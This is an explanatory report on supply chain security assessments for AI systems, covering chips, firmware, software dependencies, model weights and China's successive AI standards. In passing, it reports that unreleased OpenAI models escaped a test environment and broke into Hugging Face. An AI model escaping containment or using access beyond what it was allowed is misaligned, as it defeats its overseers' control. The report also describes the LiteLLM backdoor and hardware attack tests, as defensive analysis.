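# Supply chain security assessment of AI hardware and software as a safety requirement

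## What an AI system is built from and what a supply chain assessment asks

A supply chain security assessment is a structured check of whether the components and suppliers a system depends on will stay available, and whether the user can trust them. Governments have long run these checks on telephone equipment and office software, and some now apply them to artificial intelligence. A regulator may require a chatbot's operator to account for its chips, or a ministry may refuse to buy a model until someone has vetted the company behind it. China wrote such a requirement into its safety rules for generative AI in February 2024. People disagree about what these assessments are for, and much of the disagreement comes from using "supply chain security" for several different concerns.

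*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the industry as a network rather than a chain, because a company can be upstream of another in one deal and downstream of it in the next. The paper catalogues links among about 9,700 organisations, drawn from news articles, press releases and company blogs. No operator could review more than a small part of that network, so any assessment starts with a decision about how far upstream to look.

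### One chatbot, from the chip up

A company might download an open-weight model for its customer-service chatbot instead of training its own, and run it on machines in someone else's data centre. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves.

AI models run on AI accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that are built for training and operating them. Nvidia and AMD design such chips, and a separate manufacturer, most often TSMC in Taiwan, makes them. Either the designer or the manufacturer could alter the circuit, or stop delivering by choice or because a government orders it. Cen and colleagues ranked well-connected organisations by how far upstream they sit as providers, and TSMC came first. In their data on chips and computing, the top tenth of companies held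 more than 85% of the recorded relationships. That figure counts relationships found in public, mostly English-language documents, not sales. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show even more concentration.

An accelerator needs fast memory beside it, and switches and cables to connect it to other accelerators. The memory comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Server assemblers, distributors and repair shops also handle these parts, and any of them could swap one. Network parts are attractive targets for tampering because everything the accelerators exchange passes through them. For this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for laboratories that expect attacks from the most capable states, calls for encryption on the links between accelerators.

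Each of these devices carries firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs it. The device maker writes the firmware and signs the updates, so whoever holds the maker's signing key can change the behaviour of every machine that accepts its updates. A maker can also stop issuing updates, which leaves known flaws unfixed. The driver, the program through which the operating system uses the accelerator, runs above the firmware and usually comes from the chip's designer. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a driver update which changes how the chip handles decimal arithmetic can shift a model's outputs, even though the model itself has not changed.

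The next layer is the machine-learning framework, such as PyTorch, which turns a model into instructions for the chip, along with the many open-source packages around it. These are hard to withhold because anyone may keep a copy, but the volunteers or companies that maintain a package can abandon it. Altering a package is easier, since a maintainer can do it, and so can anyone who steals a maintainer's password. To measure the scale, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use. These projects pulled in 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code in all. For every line an operator chose, nearly four more arrived through packages' dependencies on other packages. No actual company runs exactly this stack, and the count includes only direct dependencies for C and C++ projects, so the totals are best read as order-of-magnitude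 estimates.

A programmer can read source code and work out what it does, but nobody can do that reliably by looking at a model's weights. The developer can change the weights, and so can anyone who later fine-tunes or compresses the model or breaks into the site that distributes it. Press reports collected by Cen and colleagues describe how unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. But once the company has its copy of the weights, the developer cannot take it back. If the company instead paid to query a model on the developer's servers, the developer could change or retire the model on its own schedule, and the company could roll back its own software but not the model.

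The last component is rented computing power. The cloud provider owns the machines, can suspend the account, and employs administrators who may be able to access what runs on them. The government of the country where the data centre is located also has some authority over it.

### Supply that stops, tampering, and suppliers under orders

Three separate things can go wrong with this stack.

Supply continuity is the ability to go on obtaining, repairing and updating a component. An export control, a rule under which a government licenses or forbids the sale of a technology abroad, can interrupt supply, and neither the buyer nor the seller controls that decision. At the end of 2025, according to a news report in the data of Cen and colleagues, the Chinese company ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan (US$14 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2026, provided that Nvidia could sell its H200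 accelerator in China, which depended on export controls. If the rule also covers spare parts and software updates, a buyer may lose support for chips it already owns.

Someone can tamper with a component. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call models from many providers. Early in 2026, as Cesarano and Monperrus recount, attackers compromised software that LiteLLM's automated build system relied on and published a LiteLLM release containing a backdoor, a hidden function that bypasses a program's normal behaviour or protections. The backdoor stole cloud passwords and other access keys from machines that installed the release. A check of where the release came from would have found nothing wrong, because the project's legitimate build system had produced it. The attack violated component integrity, which means that a chip, program or model is what its maker intended and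 that nobody has altered it.

The usual technical defences against tampering come up repeatedly in this field:

- **Secure boot** is a start-up process that runs only software whose signature the device has verified. A small piece of code fixed in the chip checks the signature on the next piece of software before handing over to it, that piece checks the one after, and the process halts if a signature does not match. The check establishes who signed the software. It does not establish that the software is harmless.
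- A **hardware root of trust** is a protected part of the chip that holds keys and anchors these later checks. Everything above depends on it, and nothing in the running system can check it in turn, so its soundness rests on the people who designed and manufactured it.
- **Attestation** is a signed report by which a device proves its identity and what software it is running. The company renting machines for its chatbot could request such a report and compare it with a list of approved software before sending the weights over.

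Thiergart and colleagues want the root of trust and attestation built into the accelerator itself, so that protection holds even when an attacker controls the server around it. They also warn that buyers have to press chip makers for these features early, because they take years to develop.

The remaining worry is that a supplier may act under hostile direction, even if it has done nothing wrong so far. Suppose a company makes excellent network cards, and laboratories have taken them apart and found nothing. In a crisis, the company's home government orders it to send out a firmware update that disables every card in a rival country. Secure boot would accept the update because it is properly signed. Earlier tests could not have found the fault because it did not exist before the update.

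This differs from a hostile state breaking into a friendly supplier. *An Achilles Heel of Today's Armed Forces*, a paper from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, describes such a break-in. On the first day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian military intelligence hijacked a satellite provider's software update to cut the Ukrainian military's connections. A review of the provider's owners would have missed this. The same paper mentions the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled some 8.5 million devices in 2024. That was an honest mistake, and it shows that bad engineering can do as much damage as hostile interference.

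A component can pass on one concern and fail on another. An H200 may be exactly the chip Nvidia designed and still be a poor choice for a Chinese company to depend on. LiteLLM was about as hard to cut off as any software, but it carried a backdoor. The imaginary network cards were plentiful and clean. A remedy for one concern may also do nothing for another. A buyer who stockpiles chips is still exposed if they contain a backdoor, and laboratory tests cannot keep an export licence in force. Remedies can also conflict, since a buyer who drops a foreign supplier for fear of its government may be left with fewer sources and a less certain supply.

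### The definition in Chinese standards

China has a published definition that covers part of this ground. It derives from GB/T 43698-2024, a recommended national standard on software supply chains that appears in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology* (2024) and took effect on 1 November 2024. ZGCMCA's *Assessment specifications for the security of industrial internet product supply chains* (2025), from a mobile communications industry association, adapts that standard's wording and extends it to hardware. On this definition an assessment examines the risks that arise for buyer and supplier while a product is under development, in delivery, in use and at the end of its life. The risks are of three kinds:

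- supply relationship risks, such as interrupted supply, restricted functions or degraded service;
- technical security risks, such as software vulnerabilities;
- intellectual property risks, such as breaches of a software licence.

The supply relationships heading covers suppliers that stop selling, as well as those that keep selling but disable features or answer support calls more slowly. Technical risk includes both tampering and unintentional bugs. Intellectual property is also a supply chain risk because a licence dispute can force a product off the market, just as an embargo can.

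ZGCMCA's specifications cover hostile direction through their grading rather than under a separate heading. Assessors look at where a manufacturer is registered, who has invested in it and who its legal representative is. At the lowest of five grades, this check applies to the makers of the whole device and its main assemblies; at higher grades, it also covers the makers of individual components. The grades run from "basic substitution" to "full substitution", and the share of code that a developer must have written itself rises from 30% to 95%. A security assessment graded this way largely measures how far a product does without foreign technology. Some of the tests are also rather blunt. At the top grades, an outside software component counts as a supply risk if it has gone more than six months without an update, even if it is a small, finished library that needs none.

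Much of a supply chain assessment is paperwork and interviews. The state testing body that led the drafting of GB/T 43698-2024 sells an assessment based on that standard, and the China Information Security Evaluation Center (中国信息安全测评中心) describes the procedure in *软件供应链安全保障能力分级测评服务白皮书* (2025), a white paper on the service. Assessors analyse documents, interview staff, visit the site and run some technical tests. They score the applicant out of 100, and 80 is a pass. The lowest of three levels takes roughly 25 to 50 working days and costs 200,000 yuan; the highest takes 45 to 80 and costs 400,000. For the lowest level, the applicant records six facts about each piece of software, including its version and direct supplier. The highest level requires 25, including the original developer and the indirect dependencies. After an attack like the one on LiteLLM, an operator needs this kind of record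 to check quickly whether it is using the compromised release. The record is much less likely to uncover a backdoor that nobody yet knows about.

The national standard has a gap that matters particularly for AI. The State Administration for Market Regulation's text counts code-hosting platforms and companies that package open-source code as suppliers, but not open-source communities. Much of the software a chatbot runs on may therefore have no supplier to question, so the burden of assessing it falls on whoever chose to use it.

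A supply chain check can seem out of place in safety rules, where an English reader expects tests of what a model will say. This is partly a matter of language. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a clause on chip supply looks less odd in Chinese than in translation. SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) owes the word "safety" in this title to translators at Georgetown University's CSET, who chose it because they considered the text to be mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems and less about deliberate abuse or sabotage. The Chinese drafters used "security" in their own English title. The document supports both readings, since it sets pass rates for a model's answers and also tells operators to watch for denial-of-service attacks.

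People hold four different views on what governments should do with such assessments. Some want governments to focus on continuity, because a service that cannot replace or repair its chips is fragile even if the chips themselves are secure. Others want the focus to be on testing components, from the accelerator to the model weights. A third group would exclude suppliers that a rival state can direct, whatever the tests show. A fourth would keep supply chain reviews out of AI safety rules and leave them to other laws.

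## The case for assessing continuity: China's 2024 clause and its removal

People who want assessments to focus on continuity argue that a public service owes its users reliable operation. A chatbot that answers medical questions or handles a bank's customers has to stay available and patched. In their view, the service is unsafe if its provider cannot replace failed accelerators or obtain security fixes, even if all its chips are genuine and all its answers harmless.

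National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts China's cybersecurity standards, has taken this view. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), a general catalogue of AI risks and remedies, counts supply disruption among the risks that come from AI systems themselves. It warns that certain countries may use "unilateral coercive measures", such as export restrictions, to cut off chips, software and tools (PromptRiskDB's *Risks from AI systems (Risks of supply chain security)* reproduces the passage). The passage names no country, but US controls on advanced chips probably motivated it.

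TC260's safety rules suggest another reason to assess continuity, though the committee does not state it. SAC/TC260 requires operators to screen what users type in every conversation, correct faults through further training, and repeat their safety assessment after an important update. This work takes computing power, so an operator short of accelerators has to choose between doing it and serving users. The operator may also turn to brokers who cannot say where their chips have been, which would put the integrity of its hardware at risk.

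How much weight continuity deserves depends on the service. TC260 names critical infrastructure, automatic control, medical information, psychological counselling and finance as uses that need extra protection. But its supply chain clause applied equally to all services, including low-stakes chatbots.

### What the clause required

The clause is item 7 e) of TC260-003, the rules for generative AI services that SAC/TC260 released on 29 February 2024. The operator "shall" assess the supply chain security of the chips, software, tools and computing power in the systems it uses for training and inference (running a trained model to answer users), "focusing on the assessment of supply continuity and stability". The chips "should" also support secure boot and related start-up checks.

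In these rules "shall" marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation, so TC260 required the continuity check but only recommended chip integrity. The reason may have been practical, since a compulsory secure boot rule could have excluded chips that operators needed to keep their services running, but the document does not explain the choice. The item does not cover who owns a supplier or who could give it orders.

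The words "computing power" matter for smaller companies because even an operator that owns no accelerators has to consider whether its cloud provider will keep renting them out, and on what terms.

The document defines "foundation model" and "illegal information", among other terms, but not "supply chain security", "continuity" or "stability". The national definition of a software supply chain assessment took effect only in November 2024, so until then each operator had to decide for itself what it was assessing.

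A neighbouring item, 7 i), requires a recovery plan and backups of data, models, frameworks and tools. Backups protect an operator if disks fail or an open-source package is taken offline. They do little for hardware, because an operator cannot back up an accelerator, and a saved copy of a driver will not include later security fixes.

### How an operator assessed itself

Chapter 9 of the document sets out the procedure. An operator may carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. Either way, the assessor goes through every provision of chapters 5 to 8, from training data to the supply chain clause, and records a separate result for each:

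- **Conforms.** The report must include enough supporting material to back this up.
- **Does not conform.** The report must give the reasons. If the operator achieved the same safety effect by another method, it explains the method and proves that it works. If it tried and fell short, it describes what it did and how it plans to comply.
- **Not applicable.** The report must explain why.

Overall, an operator fully meets the requirements if every provision conforms or does not apply, and partially meets them if some do not conform. Recommended items do not count towards this conclusion, so an operator whose chips lack secure boot would record "does not conform" on that line but could still report that it fully met the requirements.

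If the operator did the assessment in-house, the report needs at least three signatures, from the company's legal representative, the manager in overall charge of the assessment, and the person in charge of its legal part. A legal representative who also runs cybersecurity or legal affairs may sign in both roles if the report notes this. The operator then submits the report to the authorities as part of the filing, the registration that China requires for many public AI services.

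The procedure works well for provisions with numerical thresholds, and most of the content tests have them. An assessor checks at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. The model must answer at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of the same risks. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The recommended minimum for the list of forbidden keywords is 10,000 entries.

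The clause requires a supply chain assessment but sets no numerical threshold and does not describe an acceptable result. On a literal reading, an operator that depends on one foreign chip, with no spares and no alternative supplier, can write all of this down, attach it as evidence and record "conforms", because it has done the assessment. The authorities might object when they read the filing, since the report must also satisfy whatever they require at that time, but they would be applying their own standard rather than one set by the clause.

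Disclosure alone would have had some value. Managers who signed a page admitting to a single supplier would have known about that reliance, and a regulator that collected such pages from every operator would have learned which chips the country's AI services depend on. But the clause would not by itself have made any service harder to interrupt.

### An invented operator

An invented example shows what a serious continuity assessment would have to find out. Suppose a company runs its chatbot on 10,000 accelerators, all from one foreign designer, and 9% of those still working fail each year. An export control then stops all deliveries, including spare parts. After *t* years the company has 10,000 × 0.91^*t* accelerators left, or about 7,500 after three years. The table compares this with two modest precautions. In the middle column, the company can repair half of the failures, so it loses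 4.5% a year. In the last column, it replaces failed accelerators at the end of each year from a stock of 1,000 spares until they run out.

| End of year | No resupply | Half of failures repaired | 1,000 spares in store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,100 | 9,550 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 8,281 | 9,120 | 9,200 |
| 3 | 7,536 | 8,710 | 8,372 |

Whether 7,500 is enough depends on demand. If the chatbot needs 7,000 accelerators at busy times and demand never grows, the company can meet demand for about three years and nine months without any precautions. If demand grows by 20% a year, it runs short after about fifteen months. An assessor who asked only about failure rates would miss demand growth, which is the larger part of the problem.

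The assessor would first check how many spares there are, whether anyone has tested them, and whether they include the memory modules, switches and cables that an accelerator needs to work. The repair figure needs the same scrutiny, because a workshop may depend on the designer for replacement parts or diagnostic software, and the export control that stopped the chips may stop those as well. A maintenance contract does not solve this problem if the supplier's government can forbid the supplier to honour it.

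The assessor would next check for a second source. The name of another supplier is not enough, because the assessor would also want to know how many chips it could deliver and how soon. A single decision can also cut off supply from two chip designers if both have their chips made at TSMC or both need an export licence from the same government.

Many plans of this kind would fail because of software. A model that runs on one designer's chips needs work to run on another's, because the framework, the driver and often the most heavily optimised parts of the code are specific to the chip. So the assessor would ask to see the chatbot running on the alternative chip under a realistic load, and measure how many more chips it needs there. Changing chips can also change the model's answers, as a driver update can, so the operator would be wise to repeat the content tests on the new hardware. It may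 not have time to do this in a crisis.

The table does not show the loss of updates, so the assessor would need to ask about them separately. All 7,536 surviving accelerators may run perfectly in year three on firmware that has had no security fixes since the export control took effect. The assessor would ask who else could supply fixes and, if nobody could, which machines the company could cut off from outside networks.

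Under the 2024 clause, a company that had worked through all these questions would record the same result as one that wrote a single paragraph. TC260 could have set a pass mark without much difficulty, for example by requiring operators to show that they could meet expected demand for two years without deliveries. The invented company would fail that test if demand grew and pass it if demand stayed flat, and the regulator would learn something from either result.

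### The clause from draft to deletion

The clause was short-lived. It does not appear in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), published on 11 October. That draft contains nothing on chips and no item on keeping a service running. It already has the three possible results and the three signatories, but not the overall conclusion. Its only control on upstream suppliers bars an operator from building on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) unless the model's developer has filed it with the authorities.

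By February 2024 the text included the supply chain clause, and CSET, which translated the text into English, singled out the clause as a notable addition. Nobody could have commented on the clause in the public consultation on the October draft, because that draft didn't include it.

TC260's process may help explain the late arrival. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, the committee issued a technical document, which is quicker to produce than a standard, because companies urgently needed to know how to comply with China's 2023 measures on generative AI. A technical document requires no open call for drafters, and no European company was among the main drafters. TC260 explained its draft to Chinese and foreign companies in closed sessions, where it took no formal comments, and asked for comments by email instead. Participants told SESEC that a few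 foreign companies had objected or disagreed strongly, but SESEC does not record what they objected to.

TC260 intended from the start to turn the document into a national standard, and a draft followed on 17 May 2024 under the name of the State Administration for Market Regulation. The draft keeps the supply chain clause at section 6 e), with the same wording in translation. The drafters moved it from the chapter on safety measures to the chapter on the model, under a heading for the software and hardware environment.

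The May draft also removed the procedure that gave the clause some force. Chapter 9 is gone, along with the separate result for each provision, the duty to attach evidence and the signatures. An appendix replaces it with reference points for testing training data, answers and refusals, none of which concerns supply. The rule about filed foundation models is also gone. The draft still says that an operator "shall" assess its supply chain, but it gives no instructions for recording the outcome.

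The final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, came out on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. The State Administration for Market Regulation dropped the clause from it, along with the advice on secure boot. Section 5.5, on the model's environment, keeps only the requirement to separate training systems from inference systems, which guards against data leaks and improper access. The standard keeps some related duties elsewhere, such as audits of open-source frameworks, and adds regular checks for backdoors in models. It also keeps the backup requirement, in section 6.6, so operators must still be able to restore their software after a failure, but they no longer have to consider whether they could replace their chips.

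### Possible reasons for the removal

The standard does not explain the change, and the reason is not public. Any explanation has to be inferred from the texts, which support more than one.

The drafters may have removed the clause because it was too vague to test. A long appendix to the final standard gives each requirement an evaluation method, an expected result and a verdict. To confirm that training and inference are separated, for example, the assessor looks for separate servers or for barriers such as separate virtual networks. For backups, the assessor examines the backup files and logs. To treat the supply chain in the same way, the drafters would have had to define a good result, which they had avoided doing since February 2024.

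But vagueness alone does not explain what the drafters removed, because equally vague requirements survived. Assessors must check whether an operator has combined foreign and domestic training data in a "reasonable proportion", and whether it employs enough monitoring staff for the size of its service. They could have checked for a written supply chain assessment just as easily. The appendix also allows optional items, so the advice on secure boot, which a chip either has or lacks, could have stayed as one of those.

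A change of scope fits the evidence better. The overview in the May 2024 draft lists the software and hardware environment among the sources of risk the standard is meant to address. The final version has no such overview. Its introduction directs the standard mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and ties it to the filing and testing of those services. Questions about chip deliveries and secure boot look out of place in a standard with that purpose. This is an inference from what the drafters kept, and they may have had other reasons.

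Commercial interests are another possible explanation, but the lists of drafters provide little evidence either way. Shanghai Enflame, which designs AI accelerators, and Huawei Cloud, whose parent company sells them, might both gain if operators had to worry about foreign supply. Both companies helped draft the February 2024 document and the standard that dropped the clause. So did large operators such as Baidu and Alibaba Cloud, which would have had to carry out the assessments.

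TC260 still regarded supply disruption as a risk in September 2024, when it published its governance framework. This was after the draft that kept the clause and before the standard that removed it. The committee's emphasis may have shifted since. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the framework's second version, published in September 2025, as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. That version came five months after the standard, so at most it shows where the committee's attention was heading.

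The legal position of the older document is also unclear. GB/T 45654-2025 does not state that it replaces TC260-003. It describes itself as supporting the filing process, so it is the natural standard for new filings, but neither document makes clear whether an authority may still ask an operator for the supply chain assessment.

### Where the subject may have gone

If the drafters removed the clause because it belonged elsewhere, it would most likely have moved to a standard about hardware. TC260 also produced GB/T 45958-2025, a security framework for AI computing platforms. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued it in August 2025, and it took effect on 1 February 2026. It covers the systems on which companies develop and run AI applications, usually in data centres, and Huawei is listed first among its drafters. It sets out security functions for the platform's resources,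 work scheduling and application support. Other chapters cover management tasks such as passwords, logs and audits, and divide responsibility among the providers of the platform, data, model and application. No heading mentions suppliers or continuity of supply, so there is little sign that the 2024 clause moved there.

In January 2026 TC260 adopted a practice guide on the security functions of AI accelerators, which is a likelier successor to the advice on secure boot. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) lists the guide's seven areas, which include hardware security, firmware security and cryptography, and notes that it has basic and enhanced levels and comes with assessment methods. All of this concerns the security of the chip itself, so a chip could meet the enhanced level in every area and still be impossible to buy.

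Continuity itself turns up in a standard that has nothing to do with AI in particular. GB/T 46885-2025, which appears in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Digital supply chain* (2025), took effect on 1 April 2026. It comes from a different committee, responsible for bringing information technology into industry, and its drafters include an aircraft maker, electricity companies and a turbine manufacturer. The standard defines supply chain security broadly, as the ability to keep goods, services, information and money flowing and to prevent disruption. Its management requirements cover five subjects:

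- how well the supply chain adapts;
- business continuity;
- technical reliability;
- data security;
- stable funding.

The 2024 clause had no equivalent of the assessment procedure in GB/T 46885-2025. One chapter of that standard covers the indicators, methods and process of an assessment, and a normative appendix, which forms part of the requirements, contains the system of indicators. The standard is meant for manufacturers and their supplier networks, though, so a chatbot operator that adopted it would have to decide for itself what counts as a critical material. Accelerators would be an easy choice, but it is less obvious how to treat an open-source framework that nobody sells, or a model that the operator reaches only through another company's servers. GB/T 46885-2025 is also a recommended standard with no link to the filing of AI services, so an operator can ignore it without putting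 its registration at risk.

Customers may still ask AI providers about continuity. CIIPA's *Security capability requirements for the supply chain of critical information infrastructure* (2025), an industry alliance's standard in force since March 2025, covers supplier risk, the conditions for admitting suppliers, and external components. A power company that follows it could reasonably ask an AI provider how long its service would last without new chips. The provider would then need the answers that the 2024 clause called for, and the customer could refuse to sign the contract if they were unsatisfactory.

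## The case for testing every component: the chips

An operator with a full store of spare accelerators still has to decide whether to trust them. People who favour testing would publish a list of tests, open it to makers from any country, and accept the chips that pass. A maker that fails learns what to fix, and a second laboratory can repeat any test whose result is in doubt. Buyers also don't have to guess at a foreign government's intentions, which engineers are badly placed to do. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) argues that foreign customers are more likely to use a country's cloud services if they can check the operator's claims about the hardware for themselves.

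China has a specification of this kind for AI accelerators in data centres. The Cyber Security Association of China (中国网络空间安全协会) issued the specification, T/CSAC 024-2025, on 28 November 2025, and it took effect on 28 May 2026. As an association standard, it is voluntary, but it is intended as a reference for testing and certification. It has 19 items in seven areas, and each item has its own test. A chip must pass the 11 required items to conform. The other eight are recommendations, and makers can choose whether to have them tested without affecting the chip's conformity.

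### The mandatory tests

The mandatory items fall in six of the seven areas. The seventh, data protection, contains only recommendations.

| Area | Requirement | What the assessor does | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The chip has a unique identity | Reads the maker's evidence, or queries the chip | Either one shows a unique identity |
| Interfaces | Debug ports can be closed | Reads how the maker closes them, then checks that this works | Every debug port has an effective way to close it |
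| Interfaces | No interface bypasses the protection around the chip's memory | Scans for interfaces and tries to get data or logs without authentication | No internal data comes out |
| Interfaces | Debug and serial ports require authentication | Reads the design, then tries to bypass the check or guess the credentials | The check holds, and the credentials are protected |
| Firmware | No high-severity flaw that became public more than six months ago, and a process for handling flaws | Scans the firmware against public databases and reads the maker's procedures | No such flaw, and a process in place |
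| Firmware | The chip can recover from damaged firmware | Simulates damage, for example by cutting the power during an update | The chip restores its firmware and starts normally |
| Firmware | The chip checks updates before installing them | Alters an update and tries to install it; checks that releases carry a signature or equivalent | The altered update fails, and the origin of real ones is verifiable |
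| Firmware | The chip rejects older versions | Tries to install firmware with a lower version number | The installation fails |
| Secure storage | Keys sit in protected storage on the chip | Reads the design, then tries to read or change the keys | Nobody can do so without authorisation |
| Cryptography | The chip's cryptography meets at least level 1 of GM/T 0008-2012, a Chinese standard for security chips | Asks the maker for a certificate | The maker produces one |
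| Fault detection | The chip detects power loss, broken links and damaged firmware | Reads the design, then simulates each fault | An alarm or a log entry appears |

A debug port is a connection that engineers use to inspect and control a chip while developing it. If the maker leaves it open on the finished product, anyone who can reach the circuit board may be able to read the chip's memory.

Older firmware needs its own test because it can be correctly signed and still contain a dangerous flaw that the maker has since fixed. If the assessor builds firmware with a lower version number and the maker has not signed it, the chip may reject it for the missing signature, in which case the assessor learns nothing about how the chip treats old versions. A sound test needs a real earlier release, or a build that the maker has signed for the purpose.

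The six-month rule gives makers time to repair a flaw before it counts against them, but it also lets a chip pass with a severe firmware flaw that has been public for five months. Flaws below high severity never count, and the scan finds only flaws that somebody has already reported.

There is a larger gap between the update test and the start-up test. Rejecting altered updates protects a chip only against tampering that arrives as an update. Someone who gets hold of an accelerator card in a warehouse may be able to rewrite its firmware memory directly. Secure boot would catch this the next time the card started, but it is only a recommendation. The mandatory recovery test might also catch it, since the assessor may simulate tampering as well as damage, but the only example given is a power cut.

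### The tests that are only recommended

The recommended items include most of the defences that hardware security specialists would ask about first. For secure boot, the assessor reads the design and the start-up logs, alters the firmware or boot program, and checks that the originals carry signatures. The text is inconsistent about how a chip should respond to altered firmware. The requirement allows it either to stop or to raise an alarm, but the expected test result is that it cannot start normally, so a chip that raised an alarm and carried on would meet the requirement but fail the test.

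Another recommendation concerns side channels. A chip's timing, power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the data it is processing, so someone who measures them may be able to work out a secret key. This matters a great deal for attestation, which needs a private key inside the chip, because anyone who extracts that key can forge the chip's reports. As Ruiloba Portilla explains, secure boot needs only a public key on the device, which the maker has to protect from being overwritten.

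The laboratory takes at least 100,000 measurements while the chip is using its root key, the protected key from which it derives others, and checks them for any sign of the key. It needs this many because a single measurement is mostly noise. Averaging *n* measurements reduces random noise by a factor of √*n*, so 100,000 measurements reduce it by a factor of about 316. A leak still too faint to see might show up in a million measurements, which would reduce the noise by a further factor of about three. A pass therefore means that the laboratory found no leak at that level of effort, though an attacker with more resources could search more thoroughly.

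Fault injection means deliberately disturbing a chip to make it skip a step. In this test, the laboratory varies the voltage, clock frequency or temperature at least 10,000 times during start-up and checks whether the chip gets past secure boot without a valid signature. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 10,000 fail is (1 − *p*)^10,000, or about 5% when *p* is 0.0003. If all the attempts fail, that is good evidence that fewer than about three in 10,000 would succeed under the conditions tested. It does not show that none would, and a thief who has the chip can keep trying.

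A trusted execution environment is a part of the chip that keeps data and programs secret while the chip works on them, even from the operating system. The assessor tries to read or change the environment's contents through the operating system, through the software that divides one machine among several customers, and with physical probes. A company that runs its chatbot on rented machines has a strong interest in this protection because it would keep the model's weights from the cloud provider's administrators. The remaining recommendations cover an identity certificate based on the hardware root of trust, control over access to the start-up firmware, and a built-in root key for encrypting models and data.

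The drafters do not explain why they recommended these items but did not require them. They may have wanted to keep existing chips usable, as TC260 perhaps did when it only recommended secure boot in February 2024. Physical attacks are harder in a guarded data centre than on a phone or a bank card, which is a fair reason to give side channels and fault injection lower priority. It is a weaker reason not to require secure boot, which also protects against tampering before a chip reaches the building. A chip can conform to T/CSAC 024-2025 without meeting the eight recommended items, so a buyer would do well to ask for the results on those too.

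### How much depends on the maker

The assessor relies at least partly on the chip maker's documents in 12 of the 19 tests, including 7 of the 11 mandatory ones. Usually the assessor reads the documents first and then does a practical check. For the unique identity and cryptography tests, documents alone are enough.

The laboratory also needs the maker's help with the most demanding tests. For side-channel tests, the maker tells the laboratory where on the chip the key is used and supplies a signal that marks the exact moment of use. It supplies a similar signal for fault injection. This makes the tests tougher, because the laboratory can take all its measurements at the right moment, which an outsider would first have to find. But the laboratory has to trust the signal, and a maker that marked the wrong moment, by mistake or on purpose, could get a clean result for a chip that leaks.

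T/CSAC 024-2025 does not require the firmware's source code or the chip's circuit design, so the assessor examines the chip almost entirely from outside and would be unlikely to notice a hidden circuit that stayed inactive during the tests. It also does not specify how many chips to test, how to choose them, or when a result expires. A maker could therefore submit a carefully chosen sample, and could release new firmware a month later and still cite the old result.

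A buyer can learn about a chip's design by testing a few samples, but also has to know that the delivered chips match that design. Identity certificates help because the buyer can use them to check that each chip is the maker's own product. Ruiloba Portilla describes a stronger method for whole machines, which will not start until the customer enters a secret known only to the customer and the manufacturer. Neither method protects a buyer against tampering by the manufacturer itself.

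### TC260's guide and the Western schemes

On 12 January 2026, about six weeks after the association published its specification, TC260 issued its practice guide on AI accelerators. Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026), a monthly list of new rules, records that the guide took effect the same day, four months before T/CSAC 024-2025. Its seven areas match the association's, in the same order, and Digital Policy Alert's summary gives the same account of an accelerator's main parts. This suggests that the two texts have a common origin. The guide's basic and enhanced levels probably correspond roughly to the mandatory and recommended items in the association's text. Levels are more useful to a buyer, who can write "enhanced" into a contract instead of listing eight optional tests.

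*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US standards agency NIST, sets out how makers can protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect changes that get through and restore a clean copy. The guidelines are voluntary, and buyers can use them to decide what to ask of suppliers. When NIST announced them, it noted that some devices rarely or never receive a firmware update. Compared with these guidelines, the mandatory part of T/CSAC 024-2025 covers protected updates and recovery well, but the standard leaves the detection of altered firmware at start-up largely to its recommendations.

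A closer counterpart comes from the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware. In 2023 it launched S.A.F.E., a standard procedure under which outside reviewers examine a device's hardware and firmware. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe it from the reviewers' side, at the security company NCC Group. The review starts from a threat model, a written account of who might attack the device and how. Reviewers get internal design documents, circuit diagrams and access to the maker's engineers. They then work through up to three scopes, each of which builds on the one before:

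- flaws that would let someone take over a single component, which can involve reading the firmware's source code;
- the way components interact, and which of them trust each other;
- resistance to physical attack.

For the third scope, IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) recommends reviewing the chip's design code and testing for side channels and fault injection. NCC Group's reviewers report that when they tried fault injection on the main chip of one device, they quickly showed that an attack on its secure boot was plausible. This is a single, unnamed device, and NCC Group sells such reviews, but the result suggests that a scheme that leaves fault injection testing optional will miss real weaknesses.

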